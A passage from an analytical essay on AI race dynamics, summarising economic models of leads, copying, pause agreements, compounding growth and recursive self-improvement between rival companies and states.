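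In other models the follower stays in the race but falls further behind, a pattern called increasing dominance. Harris and Vickers showed in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) that the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Rasmusen explains that competition costs most when the two sides are level, so a leader who stays ahead both keeps its profits and avoids that cost. A follower who draws level gains profits but has to bear the cost, so it has less reason to try. In the last round there is no later competition to avoid, and both try equally hard. In some other models the follower tries harder and the lead keeps changing hands. Rasmusen warns that general models of rivalry are hard to construct because so many influences are at work.

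### Why followers stay in

ε-preemption disappears if the follower has some way of jumping ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues showed this by splitting the research into two stages, a breakthrough and then the development of a patentable design.

Some invented figures show how their formulas work. Each company has a 20% chance a year of making the breakthrough, at a cost of 6 a year. Development then has a 20% chance of success a year, costs 10 a year and leads to a patent worth 100. At a 5% interest rate, development is worth 40 to a company that does it alone, and 22 to each of two companies that do it at the same time. While neither company has made the breakthrough, a 20% chance a year of gaining 40 is worth 8 a year, which is more than the cost of 6. Both companies therefore work on the breakthrough, although both would lose money if neither ever quit. Once one of them succeeds, the other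 would gain only 22 from a breakthrough. A 20% chance a year of that is worth 4.4 a year, which is less than the cost of 6, so it quits.

Hidden research has a similar effect. If each company sees its rival's spending only after a delay, the follower can catch up before the leader responds, so it has a reason to stay in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues found that ε-preemption returns as the delay shrinks to zero.

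A follower can also gamble. In Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), each competitor chooses between steady progress and a risky move that could carry it well forward or set it back. Only the competitor currently ahead can win. The follower gambles for as long as it stays in the race, even if gambling slows it down on average, and quits only when the leader is far enough ahead. The leader sticks to steady progress when the gamble has a poor average return. If the gamble's average return is slightly better than that of steady progress, the leader also gambles when the follower is close to quitting, hoping to drive it out. A bigger prize or a lower cost of competing keeps the follower in for longer. Unlike the reckless trailing state in Roussel and colleagues' model, this follower harms only itself when its gamble fails.

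Smaller prizes along the way can also keep a trailing competitor in the race. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, modelled a race as a series of battles, each won by the side that spends more. If both sides value the final prize equally, a one-battle lead is worth the whole prize to the leader, and the follower's position is worth nothing. Suppose the final prize is worth 100 and each battle brings its winner another 20. By their formulas, a side that is two battles behind wins the next one half of the time, because both sides are fighting only over the 20. A side that is one battle behind wins only about 8% of the time, because the leader has 120 at stake against the follower's 20 and the follower usually spends nothing. In AI, the revenue from each new generation of models would be like the prize for winning a battle.

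In a tug-of-war, a competitor wins by getting a set number of battles ahead, and every win for the follower cancels one of the leader's. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that the follower becomes discouraged even though it can always catch up. As the lead grows, the leader's chance of winning the next battle approaches 100%, even if many battles remain before the finish.

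They trace the discouragement to the rule that only the total number of wins counts, not their order, so an early win never loses its value. If a competitor must instead win a set number of battles in a row, one defeat wipes out its run. When the required run is long enough, both sides keep fighting so hard that their total spending comes close to the value of the prize. A tug-of-war that sometimes resets to level can have the same effect. An AI race would be like this if new methods regularly made old leads worthless. If the leader's chips, data and staff carried over from one generation to the next, the follower would have more reason to give up.

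### Diffusion and catch-up time

None of these followers learns anything from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds diffusion. Capability in this model runs from 0, for a system that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the follower's own research at a constant speed, its progress is

follower's speed = a + δ × G

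where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower copies quickly when there is a lot to copy and stops copying when it draws level.

Suppose the leader halts. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed, a + δG. Call G + a/δ the adjusted gap. It shrinks as fast as G does, because a/δ is constant, and its speed works out as δ times its own size. Anything that loses a fixed share of itself each month decays exponentially, so after t months the adjusted gap is its starting value times e^(−δt). The follower draws level when G is zero, at which point the adjusted gap has fallen to a/δ. Solving for the time gives the catch-up time:

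T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The raw lead is the gap divided by the follower's present speed, or G ÷ (a + δG). It is shorter than T because the calculation holds that speed constant, whereas diffusion slows as the gap closes.

Some round numbers show the difference. Say the gap is 6 units and the follower covers 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which makes δ 0.133. The raw lead is 6 months. If the leader stops, the follower's progress looks like this:

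| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed (units a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers two thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan runs the calculation in reverse, using a raw lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months to find how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, catch-up time divided by raw lead is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u. This equals 2 when u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress. With the same catch-up time, a raw lead of 4 months would imply 94%, and one of 8 months would imply 58%.

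Gan takes the 6 and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and calls them judgements. Neither figure was measured. The 80% is therefore the diffusion share those judgements imply, not evidence that real followers get most of their progress by copying. Gan also fits a fuller version of the model, in which computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, to the same judgements. This gives a diffusion share of 81%, with diffusion closing 10.6% of the gap each month.

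Two followers that are equally far behind can pose quite different threats, because the time a follower needs to catch up depends on the source of its progress. In the fuller version of the model, a follower that is six months behind and relies mainly on diffusion needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. The same gap takes 6 months to close if the follower has kept pace entirely through its own research, and 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

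Slowing a follower down does not delay catch-up by much either. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Gan treats these changes as rough stand-ins for better security and restrictions on hardware, and does not model what either would cost.

### When both keep moving

If the leader moves at a constant speed, the gap grows by that speed each month and shrinks by a + δG. It settles where the two are equal:

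steady gap = (leader's speed − follower's own speed) ÷ δ

In an invented example, the leader advances 1 unit a month and the follower's own research adds 0.2. With δ at 0.133, the steady gap is 0.8 ÷ 0.133, or 6 units, so the follower trails by six months. Doubling δ to 0.267 halves the gap to 3 units and the delay to three months. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in 6 months at the higher δ, instead of 12.

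Doubling the leader's speed to 2 would widen the gap to 13.5 units, which the leader would cover in under seven months. The delay would hardly change, because the follower would have more to copy and would speed up too. With δ at 0.133, the delay can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.133, or 7.5 months, whatever the leader's speed. If AI systems came to speed up AI research, though, a delay of a few months could mean a far larger difference in what the two sides can do.

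The leader can also slow down without losing its place. At half speed, 0.5 units a month, the steady gap is 2.25 units and the catch-up time is about seven months. The follower overtakes only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower could through its own research, here 0.2 units a month. In Gan's fuller version, a leader that spends half of its computing power on capability research at full speed could cut that share to 0.86% and still never fall behind, but it would have almost no time to react to anything the follower did.

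The equation rests on the assumption that diffusion closes the same share of the gap each month, whatever its size. A follower that lacked the chips or staff to use what it copied would probably catch up more slowly. Gan also fixes the follower's research path in advance, so the follower never chooses to spend less because copying is cheap.

### How long restraint can last

Catch-up time also limits how long two rivals can keep an agreement to pause. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but Gan assumes that computing power goes on doubling every six months. A follower that starts a secret programme therefore catches up in 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

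In Gan's example, a pause is worth 2.5 to each side, an open race 1 and successful cheating 3.2. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, keeping that 32% chance requires more intensive inspection. From month 18.9, the inspection needed would cost more than either side gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

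The example also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss. If the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader restarts only at the end, the follower passes the leader during the pause. The leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Cheating would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do something the leader could not later undo.

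Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would hold back without inspectors. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called in September 2026 for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Only when the more advanced company's capability exceeds the level of safety knowledge is there a risk of a disaster, which would permanently end both companies' profits. Profits grow at a rate α with a company's own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

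In the simplest case, the danger is a constant λ whenever capability is above the safety level. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β) than if both advance only as fast as safety does. When λ is smaller than this, both would rather race, and no agreement to hold back can last. When λ is larger than (1 − g) × α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader does better by staying at the safety level for a while and letting its rival catch up. Between these two values, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.

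With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The distance between them is (1 − g) × β, so there would be no middle range if a rival's progress did not reduce a company's profits.

In this model, restraint requires the follower to catch up. The follower runs at full speed, and the leader slows down or stops to let it draw level. Both then advance only as fast as safety research does. If safety research is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient companies all make restraint easier to sustain.

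Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that companies keep new models to themselves for a fixed lag before deploying them, as real developers often do. A company that breaks the agreement can now run at speed 1 for the whole lag before its rival notices, which gives it a lead equal to the lag times (1 − g). The rival then races too, but it can go no faster than the company that cheated, so the lead lasts until a disaster happens.

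With the values above and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives the longest lag at which restraint survives:

| Danger (λ) | Longest lag that restraint can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Restraint fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Restraint survives any lag |

The time units do not correspond to months or years, so the table cannot be used to judge whether a three-month lag is too long. In the table, secrecy does the most harm when the danger is moderate.

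Fudenberg and Koh leave out diffusion, so the cheater's lead is permanent. If the rival could instead copy the whole lead as soon as it saw the new model, and both raced afterwards, then at a danger of 0.9 restraint could be sustained with a lag of up to about 1.06 instead of 0.61. Copying makes cheating less rewarding, which helps sustain an agreement.

They suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses AI systems for dangerous capabilities. That would shorten the lag without requiring companies to deploy anything early.

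### When copying weakens the incentive to race

In Gan's steady state, each extra unit of the leader's speed widens the gap by 1/δ, and each extra unit of the follower's own research narrows it by the same amount. With the invented speeds used earlier, raising the leader's speed from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.75 units to the gap when δ is 0.133, but only about 0.38 when δ is 0.267. Faster copying therefore makes speed less valuable to both sides if the reward depends on how far ahead a state stays over the years. The follower has another reason to spend less, because it gets much of its progress from the leader.

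This argument fails if the reward goes to whoever reaches some level of capability first and can use it immediately, because the leader still gets there first, however quickly the follower copies. Copying protects the follower only if it shortens the lead to less than the time the leader needs to exploit it. Cutting a state's lead from six months to three would remove the threat if the state needed four months to turn a new system into a lasting military advantage, but would leave the threat unchanged if it needed only one.

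A leader that expects to be copied may also hurry. If it will be the only one with a system for three months instead of six, it has less time to test the system before using it, and a government that expects to lose its advantage soon has more reason to use it now. Diffusion could therefore make the race to build AI calmer but the period just after a breakthrough more dangerous.

The leader can also use secrecy to slow diffusion. Halving the diffusion rate δ doubles the steady gap, and a follower that has relied on copying would have to do more research of its own. By Gan's reasoning, slower diffusion also gives a careful leader more time to pause or to respond to cheating. But if the leader also hides how capable its unreleased systems are, it lengthens the lag that makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A state or company could avoid this by keeping its methods secret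 while letting outsiders check how capable its systems are.

Secrecy can also keep safety research from the follower. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower keeps advancing to the top of the capability scale after the leader has reached it. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe in that simulation is 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Both figures assume a 75% risk from the leader's own programme at full speed, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone. A leader that shared its safety work but kept its training methods secret would retain most of its lead and face a less dangerous follower.

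## Growth models and simulations: whether a lead compounds or fades

In Gan's model, a follower that learns mostly by copying stays about the same number of months behind, however fast the leader moves. But a six-month lag may leave the two nearly equal or very unequal, depending on how much the leader achieves in that time.

### Four months under three growth laws

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability exactly four months after the leader. The lead ratio, the leader's capability divided by the follower's, then equals the factor by which the leader has grown over the past four months. How the ratio changes depends on capability's growth law.

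| Growth law | Lead ratio over time |
|---|---|
| Power law: capability rises with the square of the time since the start | 2.25 in month 12, 1.44 in month 24, 1.19 in month 48 |
| Exponential: capability doubles every four months | 2 throughout |
| Hyperbolic: capability is 1 ÷ (time left before a fixed date) | 1.33 with 12 months left, 2 with 4 months left, 5 with 1 month left |

Under power-law growth, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks towards 1, so the follower ends up almost level while still four months behind. Under hyperbolic growth, when the leader is one month from the date at which the formula reaches infinity, the follower is five months from it, so the leader is five times as capable. No physical process can reach infinity, so hyperbolic growth can only describe a period that ends when something runs out.

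The difference between these laws comes from the returns to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures them with an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the level of technology rises by 1% and the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Returns are diminishing when the elasticity is below 1. At 0.5, for example, doubling the level of technology raises the pace by only 41%, so the next doubling takes longer, which gives the power law in the table. An elasticity of 1 gives exponential growth. Above 1, returns are increasing. At 2, doubling the level of technology quadruples the pace and halves the time to the next doubling, which gives the hyperbolic law.

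Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers. AI might be an exception because better AI can do some of the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues call growth with an elasticity above 1 "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, a narrower meaning than usual.

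### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models what happens after one bloc of countries gets an early lead in AGI. It tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: technology (how good their AI systems are), deployment (how widely their economies use them) and hardware (the chips, data centres and power to run them). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0.69 means two to one, 4.6 means a hundred to one, and doubling a gap squares the ratio.

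yearly change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × (excess of deployment gap over hardware gap)

yearly change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λx is −0.14, the follower's copying halves the technology gap every five years. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which the gap widens by itself.

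The remaining terms connect the gaps. The leader learns from using its systems widely (β), better systems encourage wider use (ρ), and extra income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader tries to deploy more than its hardware can support, τ pulls deployment back, and only the part the hardware can run counts as usable.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the follower copies well, so that λx and λz are both negative. The gaps still widen if

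βρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, in which deployment improves technology and better technology widens deployment. The right side reflects how fast the two gaps close on their own. In his illustrative flywheel case, β and ρ are 0.9 and both λs are −0.2, so the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, and the leader pulls away even though its technology spreads.

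When hardware is scarce, the loop has to run through income, and the condition for widening gaps becomes

βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

With λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the flywheel case passes this test too, by 0.09 to 0.02. But the coefficients imply that the gaps eventually double only about every four and a half years when hardware is scarce, compared with about every year when it is plentiful.

A shortage of chips can also stop a lead from compounding. In another of Sytsma's cases, the "stable gap", β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05 and every λ is −0.15. This case passes the flywheel test (0.08 against 0.0225) but fails the hardware test (0.01 against 0.015). The lead lasts for years without growing, but it would compound if the leader had all the chips it wanted.

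### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these coefficients, so Sytsma drew each one independently from a range in which every value was equally likely. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, 500 for every combination of four head-start lengths and two assumptions about capital. Investment either follows productivity immediately (fast capital) or builds up gradually from savings (slow capital).

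| Head start | Capital | Gaps close | Gaps widen, but income gap stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The results for 6 and 12 months are between these or close to them. A longer head start hardly changes how often the gaps close, because the equations are linear and only the coefficients determine whether a gap grows or shrinks. But it puts the leader further along, so more runs reach a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher at the end, a much smaller gap than the word "divergence" suggests.

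Across all the combinations, 2,024 runs reached the 100-fold gap. λx was positive in 1,942 of them (96%). Another 80 reached the gap through the hardware loop and 2 through the flywheel. Sytsma's blog summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years for runs with positive λx and 14.5 years for the rest.

### How much the ranges decide

Sytsma drew λx from between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the range is positive. Every run with a positive λx diverges. Because λz is always negative in his ranges, a positive λx makes the right side of the flywheel condition negative, and any values of β and ρ then satisfy it. His choice of ranges therefore guaranteed that roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would diverge.

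The results are more useful when split by the sign of λx. About 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a 100-fold gap, against about 5% of the others. Someone who gives self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance, and accepts everything else in the model, would expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time instead of 51%. Sytsma says that the results describe the structure of the competition and are not forecasts.

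His upper limit of 0.50 depends on several assumptions. Eth and Davidson's 2025 report on automated AI research estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, or 1.4 log units a year, and that automating the research would speed this up three- to sixfold. He used that doubling time and assumed a fourfold speed-up, which adds three times the normal progress. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra progress after others copy it. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be 0.21.

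A further problem is that 0.53 is the amount by which the technology gap would widen each year, whereas λx is a coefficient that multiplies the gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. The lead grows faster in the model than the underlying calculation supports when the gap is larger than 1, and more slowly when it is smaller.

The ranges for the flywheel are generous too. Sytsma let β and ρ take any value from 0 to 1 and says that the historical record doesn't establish their values. About 86% of the possible draws with a negative λx meet the flywheel condition. Pure flywheels almost never appear in the results, though, because growing deployment soon reaches the hardware limit, which slows the gap's growth or closes the gap. The finding that a lead rarely becomes overwhelming without self-reinforcing technology therefore depends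 heavily on hardware staying scarce.

### Reacting late

Sytsma also tested two strategies a follower could use once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's chips and supply chains, which slows both its research and its hardware growth. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower limits where the leader can sell and deploy its systems.

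| Strongest version of the policy | Self-reinforcing technology | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Averts 12% of 100-fold gaps | Averts 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Averts 1% | Averts 19% |

The 12% partly reflects how weak the policy is in the equations. The strongest denial lowers λx by 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.50. The technology gap would stop reinforcing itself only if λx started below 0.06, which is about an eighth of the positive range. A policy with more effect on the leader's research would avert more of the gaps.

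To carry out such a policy, a follower would have to deny supplies to an economy five times as rich. That seems possible only if the follower controlled something the leader could not make or buy elsewhere.

Sytsma concludes that the timing of a reaction matters more than its strength. This fits the cases with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial averted about 25% of the gaps if it began early. It fits the other cases less well, because starting strong denial a little later made little difference there, while at a fivefold gap the strongest denial averted 93% and the weakest only 30%.

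### When AI cannot fully replace people

In the RAND model one unit of AI labour can replace human labour in any task. A country's effective labour per person is 1 + ηa, where a is the amount of AI labour per person and η is its productivity compared with a human's. Adding AI therefore raises effective labour without limit. Sytsma points out that this follows from common definitions of AGI, and in an appendix he replaces it with

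effective labour per person = [1 + (ηa)^ε]^(1/ε)

where ε is 1 if AI replaces people perfectly and lower if it does so less well. He argues that imperfect replacement changes the size of the income gap but need not prevent a decisive economic advantage.

That holds if ε is between 0 and 1, which is the only range his appendix considers. Below 0, AI and people are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. Suppose the leader's ηa is 100 and the follower's is 10:

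| How well AI replaces people | Leader's effective labour | Follower's effective labour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (ε = 1) | 101 | 11 | 9.2 |
| Fairly well (ε = 0.5) | 121 | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| Poorly (ε = −1) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

In the last row, the leader has ten times as much AI labour but gains only 9% from it, because both countries are limited by the work that people still have to do. Better technology could still give the leader a higher income, but its extra AI labour would add too little income to drive the deployment loop. If some tasks continue to need people, for legal or physical reasons, the last row may describe an economy with very capable AI better than the first row does.

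The model also leaves out alliances, trade in goods, and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI. It describes incomes, and Sytsma takes no position on whether a richer bloc could turn its income into military or political control.

### Leads without a sudden leap

Many people who doubt that anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage expect AI to spread as the Industrial Revolution did. Kokotajlo (2019) summarises their view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. They expect that growth will be continuous, that many projects will share in it through trade and theft, that coalitions will form against whoever is in front, and that no project will be far enough ahead of the next to dominate the rest.

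He replied with a historical analogy. In a "soft takeoff", AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. According to an abstract of the post, Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, that leads of this kind had historically been enough for a state to dominate, and that the leading project could protect its lead by hoarding its innovations. A 3-year lead at 10 times the usual speed would contain about 30 years of ordinary progress, as would a 0.3-year lead at 100 times.

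The argument depends on leaks staying slow while everything else speeds up, and according to the abstract, it fails if leaks become ten times as fast. Gan's equation shows why. When diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month, the follower's delay cannot exceed 7.5 months. If the leader advances 10 times faster but leaks do not speed up, that delay is worth up to 75 months of progress at the old speed. If leaks also speed up tenfold, the maximum delay falls to 0.75 months, worth 7.5 months of progress at the old speed, the same maximum lead as before.

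In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that within a few months he had found one of the key arguments in his 2019 post "importantly flawed". He recommended leaving the post out of a collection of the year's best work and offered an improved version. The post is therefore better evidence that dominance is possible under gradual growth than that it is likely.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) argues that countries growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative sizes, but that AGI may bring a period of superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The leader could then pull away until it produced more than 99% of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, adds in a summary that the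 leader would succeed only if it tried hard.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, noted that income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but growth in total world output sped up over the past 10,000 years. For most of that time, extra output fed more people, who produced more ideas and more output. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could again add workers, in the form of chips, and growth could accelerate again.

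The lead ratio indicates how much growth Davidson's outcome needs. Suppose two countries are the same size and one follows the other's growth path after a delay. The leader produces 99% of their combined output only if it grows 99-fold during the delay. Its economy would have to more than triple every year if the delay were four years, and grow almost a million-fold a year if it were four months. Davidson's 2021 report defined "explosive growth" as anything above 30% a year, and at 30% a four-month lead makes the leader's economy only 9% larger than the follower's. A lead of a few months could still matter if the leader used it to obtain something the follower could never get, such as control of the chip supply, but growth alone would not give the leader 99% of output.

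The essay covers trade, the spread of technology and the resources of outer space, but the Forethought version sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, goes further than Davidson in one way, arguing that once AI systems do all the research, no humans will know the secrets, so human spies and departing employees can no longer leak them. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe") and the rest of the world did not attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. The second condition is demanding. A four-year lead would give other governments years of warning that one country was about to outgrow them, and a country that buys its chips, energy or machinery abroad is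 easy to embargo. A large country that makes most of these itself would be much harder to stop.

### Returns to software research

Both the RAND model and Davidson's argument depend on whether AI research can speed itself up. Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considers the case in which AI takes over the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. The return to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

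A small difference in r has a large effect over time. Suppose the first doubling takes two months, and doubling the research effort at a given level of technology doubles the speed of progress. The tenth doubling then takes about two and a half weeks if r = 1.25, and nine and a half months if r = 0.8.

In the simplest case, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled each year, which puts r at 1, exactly on the boundary. A 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI has software efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would give an r of 2.1. Another study found 2.5-fold growth for the early training stage of the largest models, which would give 0.83.

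Several economists think r would fall once AI did the research, because the supply of chips would limit progress. Both the experiments and the AI systems that design them need chips. If an experiment takes a week on all of a company's chips, a thousand more AI researchers cannot finish it sooner, though they might choose a better experiment. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how easily research labour can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. One reason is that nobody outside the companies has good data on what they spend on each.

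Gundlach and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection. They found that software improvements help large training runs more than small ones, with gains of 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by software efficiency, but software efficiency counts only up to the level of compute. If both are at 10, capability is 100. Doubling both raises capability to 400, and the usual measurement would attribute a doubling to software. But doubling software efficiency alone would leave capability at 100. If real progress is anything like this, past trends overstate what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

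A company can still hold a lead when chips are limited, but the limit changes which company is likely to hold it. If research is limited by ideas, the first company to automate it could pull away from rivals with far more hardware. If research is limited by chips, whoever owns the most has the advantage, so a follower with more chips could overtake a leader with better AI.

### How strong the feedback is now

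Cunningham and colleagues published the most direct estimate of the feedback's present strength in September 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By their estimate, progress feeds on itself if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The threshold comes from multiplying three numbers:

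r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit of log software efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1 and the last number at 6.5, so the middle one has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.15.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when evidence that AI helped engineers at all was mixed. In a survey Anthropic reported in 2026, its engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overrate such gains and because labour is only part of what research needs.

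The conclusion is sensitive to r, however. The table gives the product of the three numbers for two sizes of productivity gain since early 2025 and two rates of software progress, with research effort still tripling every year:

| Gain in research productivity | Software efficiency triples each year (r = 1) | Software efficiency grows tenfold each year (r = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
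| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the last cell is above 1, and it combines an implausibly high gain with the fastest estimate of software progress. Research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold recently, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A twofold gain is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, so the upper row seems more realistic. On these numbers, AI research is not yet accelerating by itself, and a lead of a few months does not compound this way.

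But these are averages over the period since early 2025, and the feedback is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added far more to research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic compared research decisions made by its AI systems with those made by human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Neither result converts directly into the gain per index point, but both suggest the average over the past 19 months understates the latest value.

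The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which buy more chips, and more chips make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the research loop and the loops through money add up, so the total can exceed 1 even if no single loop does. If the research loop is at 0.56, the others would have to add 0.44 to reach 1. Nobody has estimated the others, though Cunningham and colleagues list this as a next step. The loops through money are similar to Sytsma's hardware loop, but they work for a single company as well as for a bloc of countries.

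Even if acceleration starts, it may not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, total compute can fall by no more than half, and progress then slows to the pace of the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A leader that entered one four months early would gain a large temporary advantage, but the follower would close most of the gap by going through the same spurt.

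They think acceleration is more likely in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in the economy as a whole. A lead from this acceleration would be narrow, but a lead in finding and exploiting software flaws could still frighten a rival more than a broad lead in productivity.

Forecasts of when acceleration might begin differ partly because people are forecasting different things. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better software as extra chips, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Both forecasts could be right, because with diminishing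 returns a company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down, which would give its rivals time to catch up. I. J. Good, the mathematician who first described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, thought instead that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

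## Experiments, war games and stated beliefs

A government's decision to race depends on how decisive it believes a lead would be. That belief may be wrong, just as the United States was wrong when it rushed to match a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. The formal models also assume that competitors correctly work out their best move, but real people may not. Laboratory contests and war games give some evidence of how people behave in races, and public statements give some evidence of what leaders believe.

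### Spending in laboratory contests

Economists vary decisiveness in the laboratory by changing the rule that picks the winner. Two common designs are the lottery contest, which is Tullock's formula at r = 1, and the all-pay auction. With two players and a prize of 100, each should spend 25 in the lottery and bid at random between 0 and 100 in the auction, for an average of 50. Making the contest fully decisive should therefore double spending.

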